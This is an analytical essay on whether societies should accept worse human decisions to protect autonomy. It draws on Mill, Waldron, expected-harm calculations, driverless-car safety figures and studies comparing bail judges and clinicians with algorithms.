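# Whether Society Will Accept Worse Human Decisions to Protect Human Autonomy

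## What the question asks

The question, which belongs to ethics and public policy, is whether a society will accept worse human decisions to protect human autonomy, and whether it should. It comes up wherever a machine makes a type of decision with fewer errors than people do, but people want to keep making it themselves. Driving and medicine are the most familiar examples. The question would be much easier if people's mistakes harmed only themselves, but they often harm others.

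Suppose a sober, licensed adult of sound mind drives herself to work. A driverless car would take her along the same streets for the same price and would be less likely to hit someone. She knows this but prefers to drive. A pedestrian who crosses one of those streets every morning bears part of the extra risk, though he gains nothing from her preference and nobody asked him about it.

The case is close to real life. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) reports on Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities. Over more than 220 million miles, they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads, and injured 93% fewer pedestrians.

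### Autonomy

The commuter's side of the argument rests on her autonomy, meaning her capacity and standing to make her own decisions and act on them. The philosopher Carina Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, splits this capacity into two requirements, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values be her own, not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency requires that she be able to act on them, which takes freedom and a decent range of options.

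Authenticity and agency can be damaged separately. If a carmaker frightened the commuter with invented stories about driverless cars, her decision to drive would be less authentic, though she could still carry it out. A ban on human driving would reduce her agency without changing her beliefs or values. Delegating a task does not by itself damage either one. In Prunkl's example, a busy woman asks a friend to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. She keeps her autonomy because she delegated freely and knew what she was doing. By the same reasoning, a commuter who chooses the driverless car keeps her autonomy, and the threat to it begins when she is no longer allowed to refuse.

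"Standing" adds to capacity the idea that other people owe it to her to treat the decision as hers. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe this as a weighty duty that only a weightier consideration can override, and they hold that its weight varies with what is at stake. Hindering someone's religious freedom is a grave matter, while making someone stop at a red light hardly counts as a violation. Much of the dispute over driving is about how weighty the duty is there, because some people see driving as a way of getting to work and others see it as closer to a way of life.

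All this assumes that the person is competent to decide. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes a widely used test of competence, which requires four abilities: to express a choice, to understand the relevant facts, to appreciate what they mean for one's own situation, and to reason consistently from them. The commuter has all four. The test doesn't require her to choose what an expert would choose, so picking the more dangerous option is not by itself evidence that she is incompetent.

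### Harm to others and harm to oneself

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic statement of when a society may override a competent adult. Under Mill's harm principle, the only legitimate reason to compel such a person is "to prevent harm to others". Her own good is never enough, though other people may argue or plead with her. A law against drunk driving passes this test because drunk drivers kill other people.

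The principle forbids paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: someone interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because they believe it will benefit that person. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if lawmakers pass it to save motorcyclists. The word "only" matters because the same law can have several defences. A ban on human driving would be paternalistic if its purpose were to protect drivers from themselves, but it would fall under the harm principle if its purpose were to protect pedestrians.

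Harm to others, such as the pedestrian, makes compulsion a legitimate subject for debate, but whether to compel still depends on how large the harm is and what would be lost by preventing it. Mill warns later in *On Liberty* that although only damage to others, or the probability of it, can justify interference, it does not always do so. Whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, for example, but no one thinks the winner was wrong to compete.

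### Expected harm

Most of the harms in dispute are possibilities, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes. With $p$ for probability and $s$ for severity, the harm of a decision, and the extra harm of leaving it to a human, are:

$$H = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots + p_n s_n$$

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{human}} - H_{\text{machine}}$$

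American roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to government figures quoted in Marc Defant's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026). Suppose the commuter drives alone for 10,000 miles a year, with that average rate of deaths. A death counts as a severity of 1, and injuries are left out. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a quarter of the deaths are of people outside her car and that a driverless car would cut every risk by 80%.

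| Expected deaths per year | Commuter | People outside her car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drives | 0.000089 | 0.000030 | 0.000119 |
| The machine drives | 0.000018 | 0.000006 | 0.000024 |
| Extra harm from her driving | 0.000071 | 0.000024 | 0.000095 |

Her driving adds about one outsider's death every 42,000 years, so ten million commuters like her would kill about 240 more outsiders every year, and about 710 more of themselves. Under Mill's principle, a lawmaker can count the 240 deaths as a reason for compulsion but not the 710, unless the grief and hospital bills that follow a driver's own death are also harms to others. These figures use the average rate, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Distraction alone accounted for 3,208 of the 39,254 American road deaths that year. A careful driver like her has a lower rate, though nobody can say exactly how much lower.

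A risk is unnecessary if an alternative with the same benefits would avoid it. The extra risk of driving herself fits that definition if the only benefit of the trip is arriving at work, but not if she also values the driving itself, which the driverless car does not offer. That leaves open whether the benefit of driving justifies the risk, and whether she may endanger other people for it.

The formula leaves out that last worry. A one-in-a-million risk adds the same amount to the sum whether the person exposed to it chose it, tolerated it or never heard of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) argues that an adequate ethics of risk must separate risks people take voluntarily from risks that others impose on them, with or without their acceptance. It also shows that minimising expected harm can conflict with fairness. The rule would expose one person to a 90% chance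 of death rather than a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1, and many people would call that choice monstrous.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine how small a risk has to be before the pedestrian has no complaint. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low a probability of harm can be and still violate a person's rights. Some probabilities must be too low to count, because otherwise no one could drive through a town where anyone else lived without violating someone's rights.

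### How the cases differ

The commuter is one case among many, and an answer that suits her may be wrong for a surgeon. Three differences matter most.

One consideration is who bears the harm. It may be the person deciding or a third party, meaning someone affected by a decision they didn't make. Many decisions, including the commuter's, harm both.

The capacity in which the person decides also matters. The commuter decides as a private individual about her own morning, and the danger to the pedestrian is a side effect. A doctor or a judge has discretion, the authority to decide someone else's case by their own judgement, and the effect on that person is the purpose of the decision. "Autonomy" is an awkward word for a doctor's overriding a machine's recommendation. Mill made the individual sovereign over "his own body and mind", which gives a doctor no claim over the patient's. The patient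 has autonomy too, and may want the machine's answer. Professional discretion may well deserve protection, but it needs a separate justification.

The last difference is how people know the human decision is worse. Sometimes statistics show beforehand that human decisions of this type turn out badly more often than the machine's. Sometimes the evidence available at the time plainly contradicts the decision, and sometimes people discover the error only afterwards.

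| Case | Who bears the harm | Capacity | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motorcyclist rides without a helmet | The rider | Private | Statistics beforehand |
| A commuter drives although a safer driverless car is available | The driver and third parties | Private | Statistics beforehand |
| A driver pulls out although the mirror shows a cyclist | Mostly the cyclist | Private | Contradiction at the time |
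| A judge releases a defendant whom an accurate risk tool rates as dangerous | The public | Professional | Statistics beforehand |
| A doctor prescribes a drug that the patient's chart lists as an allergy | The patient | Professional | Contradiction at the time |
| A doctor sends home a patient whose ordinary symptoms turn out to come from a rare disease | The patient | Professional | Only in hindsight |

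A decision's outcome is a poor measure of its quality, so a bad outcome is only a reason to review the decision. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on risk gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load. Those in charge decide not to reinforce it, and the bridge holds when the load crosses. Hardly anyone would call that a good decision, but anyone who judges by the outcome has to. The doctor in the last row is the reverse case. The patient came to harm, but if the symptoms pointed to nothing unusual, the doctor may have decided as well as anyone could.

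### Risky and evidently false

People who object to a human decision often call it both "risky" and "wrong," but these are different claims that need different evidence.

A decision is risky because of its possible outcomes, and the person making it may know the odds as well as her critics do. The commuter who says "the machine is safer, and I would still rather drive" weighs the risk differently from them but has made no identifiable mistake. A decision is evidently false when the evidence available at the time shows it to be wrong. The doctor who prescribes the listed allergen is relying on the belief that this patient can take the drug. The chart contradicts that belief, and the doctor's tolerance for risk has no bearing on whether it is true.

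The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism makes a related distinction between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. A man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground is wrong about a fact, while a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous may only have foolish priorities. Some philosophers would allow bystanders to restrain the first man but not the second.

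Mill makes a similar argument in *On Liberty*, also using an unsafe bridge. If someone is about to step onto it and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is dangerous and not certain to collapse, the passer-by should warn him and then let him cross, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk to him. This argument works when a man risks only his own life. It is much weaker for the commuter because, although she may be the best judge of what driving is worth to her, she has no special insight into what the pedestrian's safety is worth to him. When a decision could harm a third party, uncertainty about the harm is not enough to rule out challenging the decision.

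A decision that involves no plain error can do more harm than one that does. A doctor who misreads a chart and prescribes a slightly weak dose of a mild painkiller has made a plain error, but it hurts almost nobody. Ten million commuters who know the odds and still prefer to drive make no plain error, yet at the average rate used above, their driving kills about 240 more outsiders a year than driverless cars would.

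Disagreeing with an accurate machine is usually risky, but not clearly wrong. Suppose a diagnostic system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, that only two diagnoses are possible, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the system is right in about 69% of cases and the doctor in the other 31%. Siding with the doctor every time would be a bad policy, but the disagreement alone does not show that the doctor is wrong about a particular patient. There would be clear evidence of a mistake if the system also pointed to something the doctor could check on the spot, such as an allergy on the chart.

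### Will and should

Whether society will accept worse human decisions to protect human autonomy is a matter of prediction, based on what people tell pollsters, what they buy, what they vote for and what they put up with. Whether society should accept them is a moral question that polling cannot settle. The United States has nearly 40,000 road deaths a year, which shows that a society can tolerate a great deal of harm from human drivers, but not that the harm is justified.

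Acceptance does not necessarily depend on how much harm is done. Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections. None crashed and nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and that those deaths did not make the news.

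The philosopher Behnam Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policy on risky technology needs both ethical analysis and studies of social acceptance. Ethical analysis usually leaves out the opinions of the people affected, and so lacks facts that it needs. Studies of acceptance miss morally important features of a risk, and Taebi is especially concerned about risks that cross borders or fall on later generations. The same problem can arise with local risks. A survey of car buyers would record the commuter's wish to keep driving but not the pedestrian's view, unless he was also buying a car.

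## How a human decision is shown to be worse than a machine's

Statistical formulas were outperforming human judgment long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing how well clinicians and formulas predict people's behaviour. Clinicians weigh the facts of a case informally, while formulas combine them by fixed rules. In all of the about 20 studies that had compared the two by then, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Later research mostly found the same. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

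Many of those formulas were far from the best available, so even a simple formula can predict better than an expert. But showing that a machine has done so requires a careful study, and applying that study to any particular decision requires a further argument.

### What a comparison has to establish

Judges can be said to make worse bail decisions than an algorithm only if both serve the same goal. Suppose a judge releases a mother so that she can look after her children, but the algorithm's designers counted only missed court dates. The judge may score badly for pursuing a different goal, and the score can't show whether pursuing it was wrong.

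Once people agree on the goal, someone has to measure how well each decision serves it. Courts have records of arrests, for example, but not of crimes. Police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people, so arrest records may make a judge look more careless than she is.

A fair comparison must also give the human and the machine similar cases and account for the possibility that one is more cautious. A doctor who sees only the patients who are hard for a machine to diagnose will have a worse record than the machine even if she is the better diagnostician, and a judge who jails everyone will never release a future offender.

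Finally, the decision in question has to resemble the ones in the study. An algorithm that works well on defendants in one city may work badly in another, and the safety figures for driverless taxis come from the streets where companies chose to run them.

Few studies do well on all of this. Two of the most careful are about bail, and at first sight they contradict each other.

### Bail judges and a risk score

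After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there gives judges the unusually narrow goal of releasing most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low, where misconduct is a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only if they affect the risk of misconduct.

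The judge gets a report with two risk scores, one for each type of misconduct, and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores come from a simple points system based on facts such as age and previous arrests. The report also includes facts that the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless. Judges generally make up their minds from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes. They can override the recommendation for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

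Those overrides are hard to evaluate because a court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases him. When a judge jailed someone the algorithm would have released, nobody knows what he would have done. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants.

Angelova and colleagues get around the problem by using the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. All the judges therefore see much the same mix of people, yet some release little more than 70% of them and others more than 95%. When a judge releases nearly everyone, the researchers can observe how almost all of the defendants behave after release. No judge has to release everyone, because they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the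 people that judge released, fit a straight line, and read off the value at 100%. They then repeat this for only the defendants below a given risk score, which gives the misconduct rate that would follow if the algorithm released exactly that group.

Each judge can then be set against the algorithm at her own release rate:

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(r_j)$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge $j$ releases, $r_j$ is the share she releases, and $M_{\text{alg}}(r_j)$ is what the misconduct rate would be if the algorithm released the same share. A positive value means that her overrides raised the misconduct rate. The measure reflects how well a judge tells defendants apart by risk and does not depend on how lenient she is. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest scores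 zero.

By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, but this estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6 for the 90% figure. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

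If the city released everyone, about 14.7% would commit misconduct. Releasing only the 80% or so whom the algorithm recommends would lower that figure only slightly, to 13.8%. Yet among the people whom the judges actually released, it was 15.9%. When judges were compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

Different goals are unlikely to explain why the judges did worse than the algorithm. Some judges might have cared mainly about violent crime and not minded missed court dates, but the researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, because judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended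 to beat it on fairness too. However, tests like these can only cover goals that leave some trace in the records.

The better judges didn't override the algorithm less often than the others, and they used the facts in its formula in much the same way. The two groups seem to differ in how they used other information. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges also overreacted to news. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was out awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed.

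### A trial that favoured the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything. In a random half of the cases, the judge also saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history.

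Seeing the recommendation did not measurably change how often the judge was right. The trial never let the risk score replace the judge, so the researchers calculated upper and lower limits for how well the score would have done alone. It would have produced clearly more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. There was no clear difference in false negatives, meaning signature bonds for people who then did commit one. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, also set cash bail too often when the researchers gave it the same facts. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, so that result is weak evidence about what a current model would do.

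Whether this makes the judge better than the risk score depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes of any type, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the data don't show which is better. For violent crimes, the data favour the judge even if an unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad, according to a draft under the same title by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the risk score. These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

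The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they hold different things fixed. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so this tests only how well the algorithm ranks people by risk. The Wisconsin researchers test the risk score at the strict cut-off its designers chose. A table in the 2024 draft shows that, in cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge set cash bail in about 25% and the score recommended it in about 37%. If a quarter of the defendants would commit a new crime on release, even a score that ranked them perfectly would recommend cash bail unnecessarily for about 12 in every 100. The same score might have looked much better with a cut-off that recommended cash bail less often.

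The tools and the judges also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm on data from its own defendants and updated it several times. Its 62 judges varied enormously, and someone who studied only the best few would have concluded that judges beat algorithms. The Wisconsin judge may well have been as good as those few. Whether algorithms are better than judges can't be answered without specifying the algorithm, its cut-off, the judge it is compared with, and how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

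### When a person improves on the machine

In both bail studies the human could see the machine's advice, at least some of the time. Most proposals to keep a human in charge work like this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, though people often assume that the combination will beat both.

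That average hides two opposite effects. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
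| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems they looked at, the person had the final say. Their hypothesized explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, and people who are bad at it don't. The pattern has continued since generative AI arrived. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to review 420 newer papers and again found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Only a minority of the experiments tested the AI alone, so there is much less data for the second comparison. Results were better where the person and the AI each did a different part of the task.

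An experiment on lie detection shows how people waste good advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people read short accounts of events such as car accidents and say how likely each was to be true. Each account came with a rating from a fictitious AI model. The researchers knew which accounts were lies, so they could make the ratings correct 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

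People and models were scored by the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.50. The good model scored 0.90, but the people who saw its ratings scored only 0.76. The bad model scored 0.54 and the people who saw its ratings scored 0.57, which is not a significant difference. No group worked without AI, but in earlier research unaided people did about as well as chance, so the good model's advice probably helped a great deal. People would still have scored much higher by adopting its ratings unchanged.

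They moved furthest from the model when it was most confident that someone was lying. The scale could explain some of this, because anyone who tends to answer near the middle will be further from an extreme rating than from a moderate one. But that would apply equally to confident ratings of "true", and there the gap did not grow significantly. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying.

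Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theory of when human input helps. They split the effect of AI advice on a person into two parts:

$$\text{gain from advice} = \text{value of what the AI adds} - \text{cost of misusing it}$$

Someone who combined all the evidence perfectly would have no misuse cost. Advice would never make her decisions worse, and she would never do worse than the AI alone, because she would have its advice as well as her own knowledge. Real people make mistakes when they combine evidence, and the main one in the theory is counting the same evidence twice. For example, if a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray and an AI system flags the same shadow, she becomes too confident if she treats them as independent findings.

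How much harm this does depends on the overlap, $\lambda$, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence, where precision is the inverse of the variance. The expected squared errors of the person alone, the AI alone, and a person who uses the AI's advice but double-counts are:

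$$L_H = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H} \qquad L_{AI} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A} \qquad L_{H+AI} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

with $T = \tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. The last term is the penalty for overlap. The table below applies these formulas to invented values, with $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both set to 1 and an overlap of 60%. Lower is better.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
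|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (much worse than the person's) | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 1.0 (equal) | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 (better) | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

A weak AI makes the person slightly worse, an AI of equal ability makes her better, and once the AI is about 1.2 times as precise as she is, it does best without her. In this example, when the overlap is above 75%, the person with AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, there is always a point beyond which the AI should decide alone. That condition may not hold, because training or a better display could reduce the double-counting. The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real courtroom or clinic.

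The same theory shows how valuable independent human evidence can be. For example, a disease might affect one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system might each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both raise a flag, and they relied on different evidence, the chance is 83%. Mixed groups of doctors and AI systems seem to benefit similarly, because their errors differ and partly cancel out, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

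### When an override is worth making

People usually defend the right to override by pointing to the errors it corrects. Overrides also introduce errors, and a policy of allowing them reduces harm only if it corrects more harm than it introduces. Let $q$ be the probability that the machine is wrong in the cases where the person overrides it, $b$ the harm that a correct override prevents, and $c$ the harm that a mistaken one causes. Overriding is worthwhile on average only if:

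$$q\,b > (1-q)\,c$$

For the doctor in the previous section who disagrees with a more accurate diagnostic system, $q$ is about 31%. Siding with the doctor makes sense only when a correct override prevents at least 2.25 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. That could easily be true if she wants an extra scan for a possible cancer, but it is much less likely if she wants to cancel one.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining a group of defendants, and a judge releases 100 of them anyway. In 30 of these cases she knows a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, such as that the defendant has a place in a drug treatment programme starting the next day. In the other 70 she goes by her impression of the defendant.

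| Reason for the override | Cases | Needless detentions avoided | Released defendants who offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact the algorithm lacks | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| An impression | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| All overrides | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If a needless detention is as bad as an offence, her overrides do more harm than good, by 60 to 40. They break even if a needless detention is 1.5 times as bad, so two people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether to let her continue. But her overrides in the first row are much better than the rest. A court that let her keep only those would avoid 25 needless detentions but allow 5 more offences, which is better than either banning overrides or allowing all of them.

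The judge would have trouble learning this from experience. If she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he offends, she may well hear about it, but if she jails someone against its advice, she never finds out whether he would have offended. She can therefore go on making harmful overrides for years and feel that experience has proved her right.

### From the average to the single case

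When only the average is known about a case, the average is the best guide to it. Suppose a patient needs an operation and knows only that one surgeon loses 1 patient in 100 and another loses 5 in 100. She should choose the first, even though she will be operated on only once. Defenders of human judgement often say that statistics apply to groups and not to individuals. This fails as a general objection, and Meehl was already arguing against it in 1954.

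The objection is much stronger when a person knows something the formula doesn't. Meehl's own example, retold in the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, is a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. A clinician who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't include broken legs. But a broken leg is easy to verify and has an obvious effect on cinema-going, and Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have information that good. The bail study suggests he was right about most people. All the judges had access to facts that the algorithm left out, but only about a tenth of them used those facts well enough to beat it.

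A poor average for judges also does not show that a particular judge is poor. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too noisy to identify reliably which ones. Skill did persist to some extent. A judge who did 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases could be expected to do about 0.7 points worse in the second half. That might justify offering her training, but it is weak evidence for taking away her discretion. Similarly, the average driver's crash rate does not show that the commuter in the previous section drives badly.

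Even a perfect prediction does not settle disagreements about goals. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city is an unusually easy case because the law allows the judge to pursue only one goal. Sentencing is harder because judges may weigh several goals and the algorithms often cover only some of them. A judge may give a shorter sentence than the risk of reoffending would suggest because she thinks the crime deserves no more, and a more accurate forecast would not show that she was wrong.

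## Why a worse decision might still be the person's to make

Even if everyone agrees on the goal, the comparison was fair, and the human decision really is worse, it might still be wrong to take the decision away from the person. People often think that a woman is marrying the wrong man and also that nobody else is entitled to make the choice for her. A commuter who drives although a driverless car is safer needs an argument that the decision is still the commuter's to make. A judge who overrides a more accurate risk score needs one too, though the judge's argument may have to be different.

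Of the five arguments below, Mill's and Waldron's apply best to people making decisions about their own lives. The other three mostly concern people who decide for someone else, or what would happen to humanity if machines took over its serious decisions.

### Learning by choosing

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues roughly as follows:

1. Developing one's own judgement, feelings and character is a large part of living well.
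2. People develop these only by making choices.
3. Someone who lets others choose for her gets no practice, even if they choose well.
4. So people should be free to make their own choices, including bad ones, at their own risk.

Mill compares the mind to a muscle, which grows stronger only with use. He grants that a person might stay out of harm's way without ever using his judgement, but asks what that person would be worth as a human being. Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and try court cases, and he thinks it would be "a considerable loss" to exchange people for them. These machines replace the people themselves, so the example is not an objection to people who let machines build their houses and spend the time on something harder.

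Mill gives several reasons for not following custom blindly, and they apply equally to following a machine. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be sound in general but unsuitable for a particular person. Even a good and suitable custom develops none of her faculties if she follows it only because it is the custom. Once people know that a machine decides better for that person, only this last reason still applies.

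There is some evidence that judgement, like a muscle, weakens without use. Pilots and medical staff who rely on automation can lose skills, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). But practice improves judgement only if people find out how their choices turned out, and bail judges, for example, often don't.

A more serious difficulty is that Mill's argument supports having plenty of choices, but not any particular one. If the law stopped the commuter from driving, she would still choose her work, her friends and her beliefs, and she might develop her mind more by reading on the way to the office. Mill himself says the question is one of degree, since nobody thinks people should only copy each other or live as if experience had taught them nothing.

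A defender of Mill can reply that a large loss could go unnoticed in this way. Each time machines got better at making a decision, people could hand it over and point to all the choices they still had. No single transfer would matter much, but after enough of them people would have few choices left to practise on. This is a good reason to monitor how many choices people still make overall, but a weak reason to keep any particular dangerous one.

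### A right to choose wrongly

In *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from a remark that sounds contradictory: "That's wrong, but you have a right to do it." *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (Wright, 2010) retells his examples, which include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, someone who works for an organisation with racist leanings, and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. All of them act badly, but it would be wrong to stop them. Their right means only that others must not interfere, and anyone may still criticise what they do.

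Waldron's argument can be put like this:

1. Moral rights protect areas of choice that matter to how people define themselves, such as what to say and whom to associate with.
2. These areas contain wrong options as well as right ones, and a right that left out all the wrong options would cover little of importance.
3. So a right to choose in such an area protects some wrong choices.

According to class notes from Pomona College, Waldron makes a weaker claim, that there can be a right to do wrong, and a stronger one, that the nature of rights means there must be. The weaker claim is enough here, because if a right can protect a morally wrong choice, it can presumably protect one that is merely less accurate than a machine's.

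Wright objects that if rights exist to promote autonomy, it is unclear why people shouldn't judge directly whether each choice promotes it and protect only those that do. Joining a racist organisation, for example, probably does nothing for the joiner's autonomy. Wright finds no explicit answer in Waldron, but argues that because the people who would interfere are fallible and biased, a general rule against interfering will promote autonomy better than case-by-case judgement. In *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, Jorgensen explains the intuition that people have a right to do wrong entirely by similar caution, since wrongly interfering and wrongly holding back are not equally risky. Jorgensen adds that people can also define themselves by choosing among morally indifferent options, as long as the options differ enough in other ways.

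If people have a right to make their own decisions only because anyone who overrules them might be mistaken, better evidence weakens that right. Someone who stops a friend from driving because of a hunch may well be wrong about the danger, but a regulator with good crash data is much less likely to be. However, crash data can't show what driving is worth to a commuter, so the regulator is as likely as ever to be wrong about that.

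Herstein (2012) argues in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* that an autonomous life requires some protected freedom to do wrong, because people form their moral character partly through choices in which they could have done wrong. A man whom others had always prevented from lying could hardly take credit for his honesty. This defence does not depend on anyone's ignorance, but Herstein concedes that some objections may show that its reasons are weaker, or apply less often, than defenders of the right suppose.

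The right to make a wrong choice may not cover choices that endanger someone else. Most of Waldron's examples are acts that offend or disappoint people without injuring them. Wellman (2021), in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, accepts that people have a claim against interference when they behave badly without doing anything forbidden, but denies that this claim covers acts that violate other people's rights. Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, argues that rights protect acts whose morality reasonable people dispute, but not acts that are unquestionably impermissible.

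A doctor who knowingly prescribes a drug that the patient's chart lists as an allergy fails both tests. The commuter passes Callaghan's as long as reasonable people disagree about driving. She passes Wellman's only if the extra risk doesn't violate the pedestrian's rights. Waldron's argument can't settle whether it does because, as McCarthy points out in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, people may impose some risks without consent but not others. The law might be justified in restricting even a risk that violates no rights. Wall (2023) agrees that liberty includes some wrongful choices but rejects the view that only other people's equal liberty can justify restricting it.

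### Owing someone a human decision

Neither Mill nor Waldron is much help to a judge, because the life she is deciding about is not hers. A different argument begins with the person whose life it is. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends it for judges, doctors and fellow citizens:

1. People owe each other recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a person.
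2. When a decision could change someone's life, showing this respect takes a decision-maker who understands what is at stake for that person and accepts responsibility for the outcome. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So in at least some high-stakes cases people have a moral right to a human decision, whatever the law provides.

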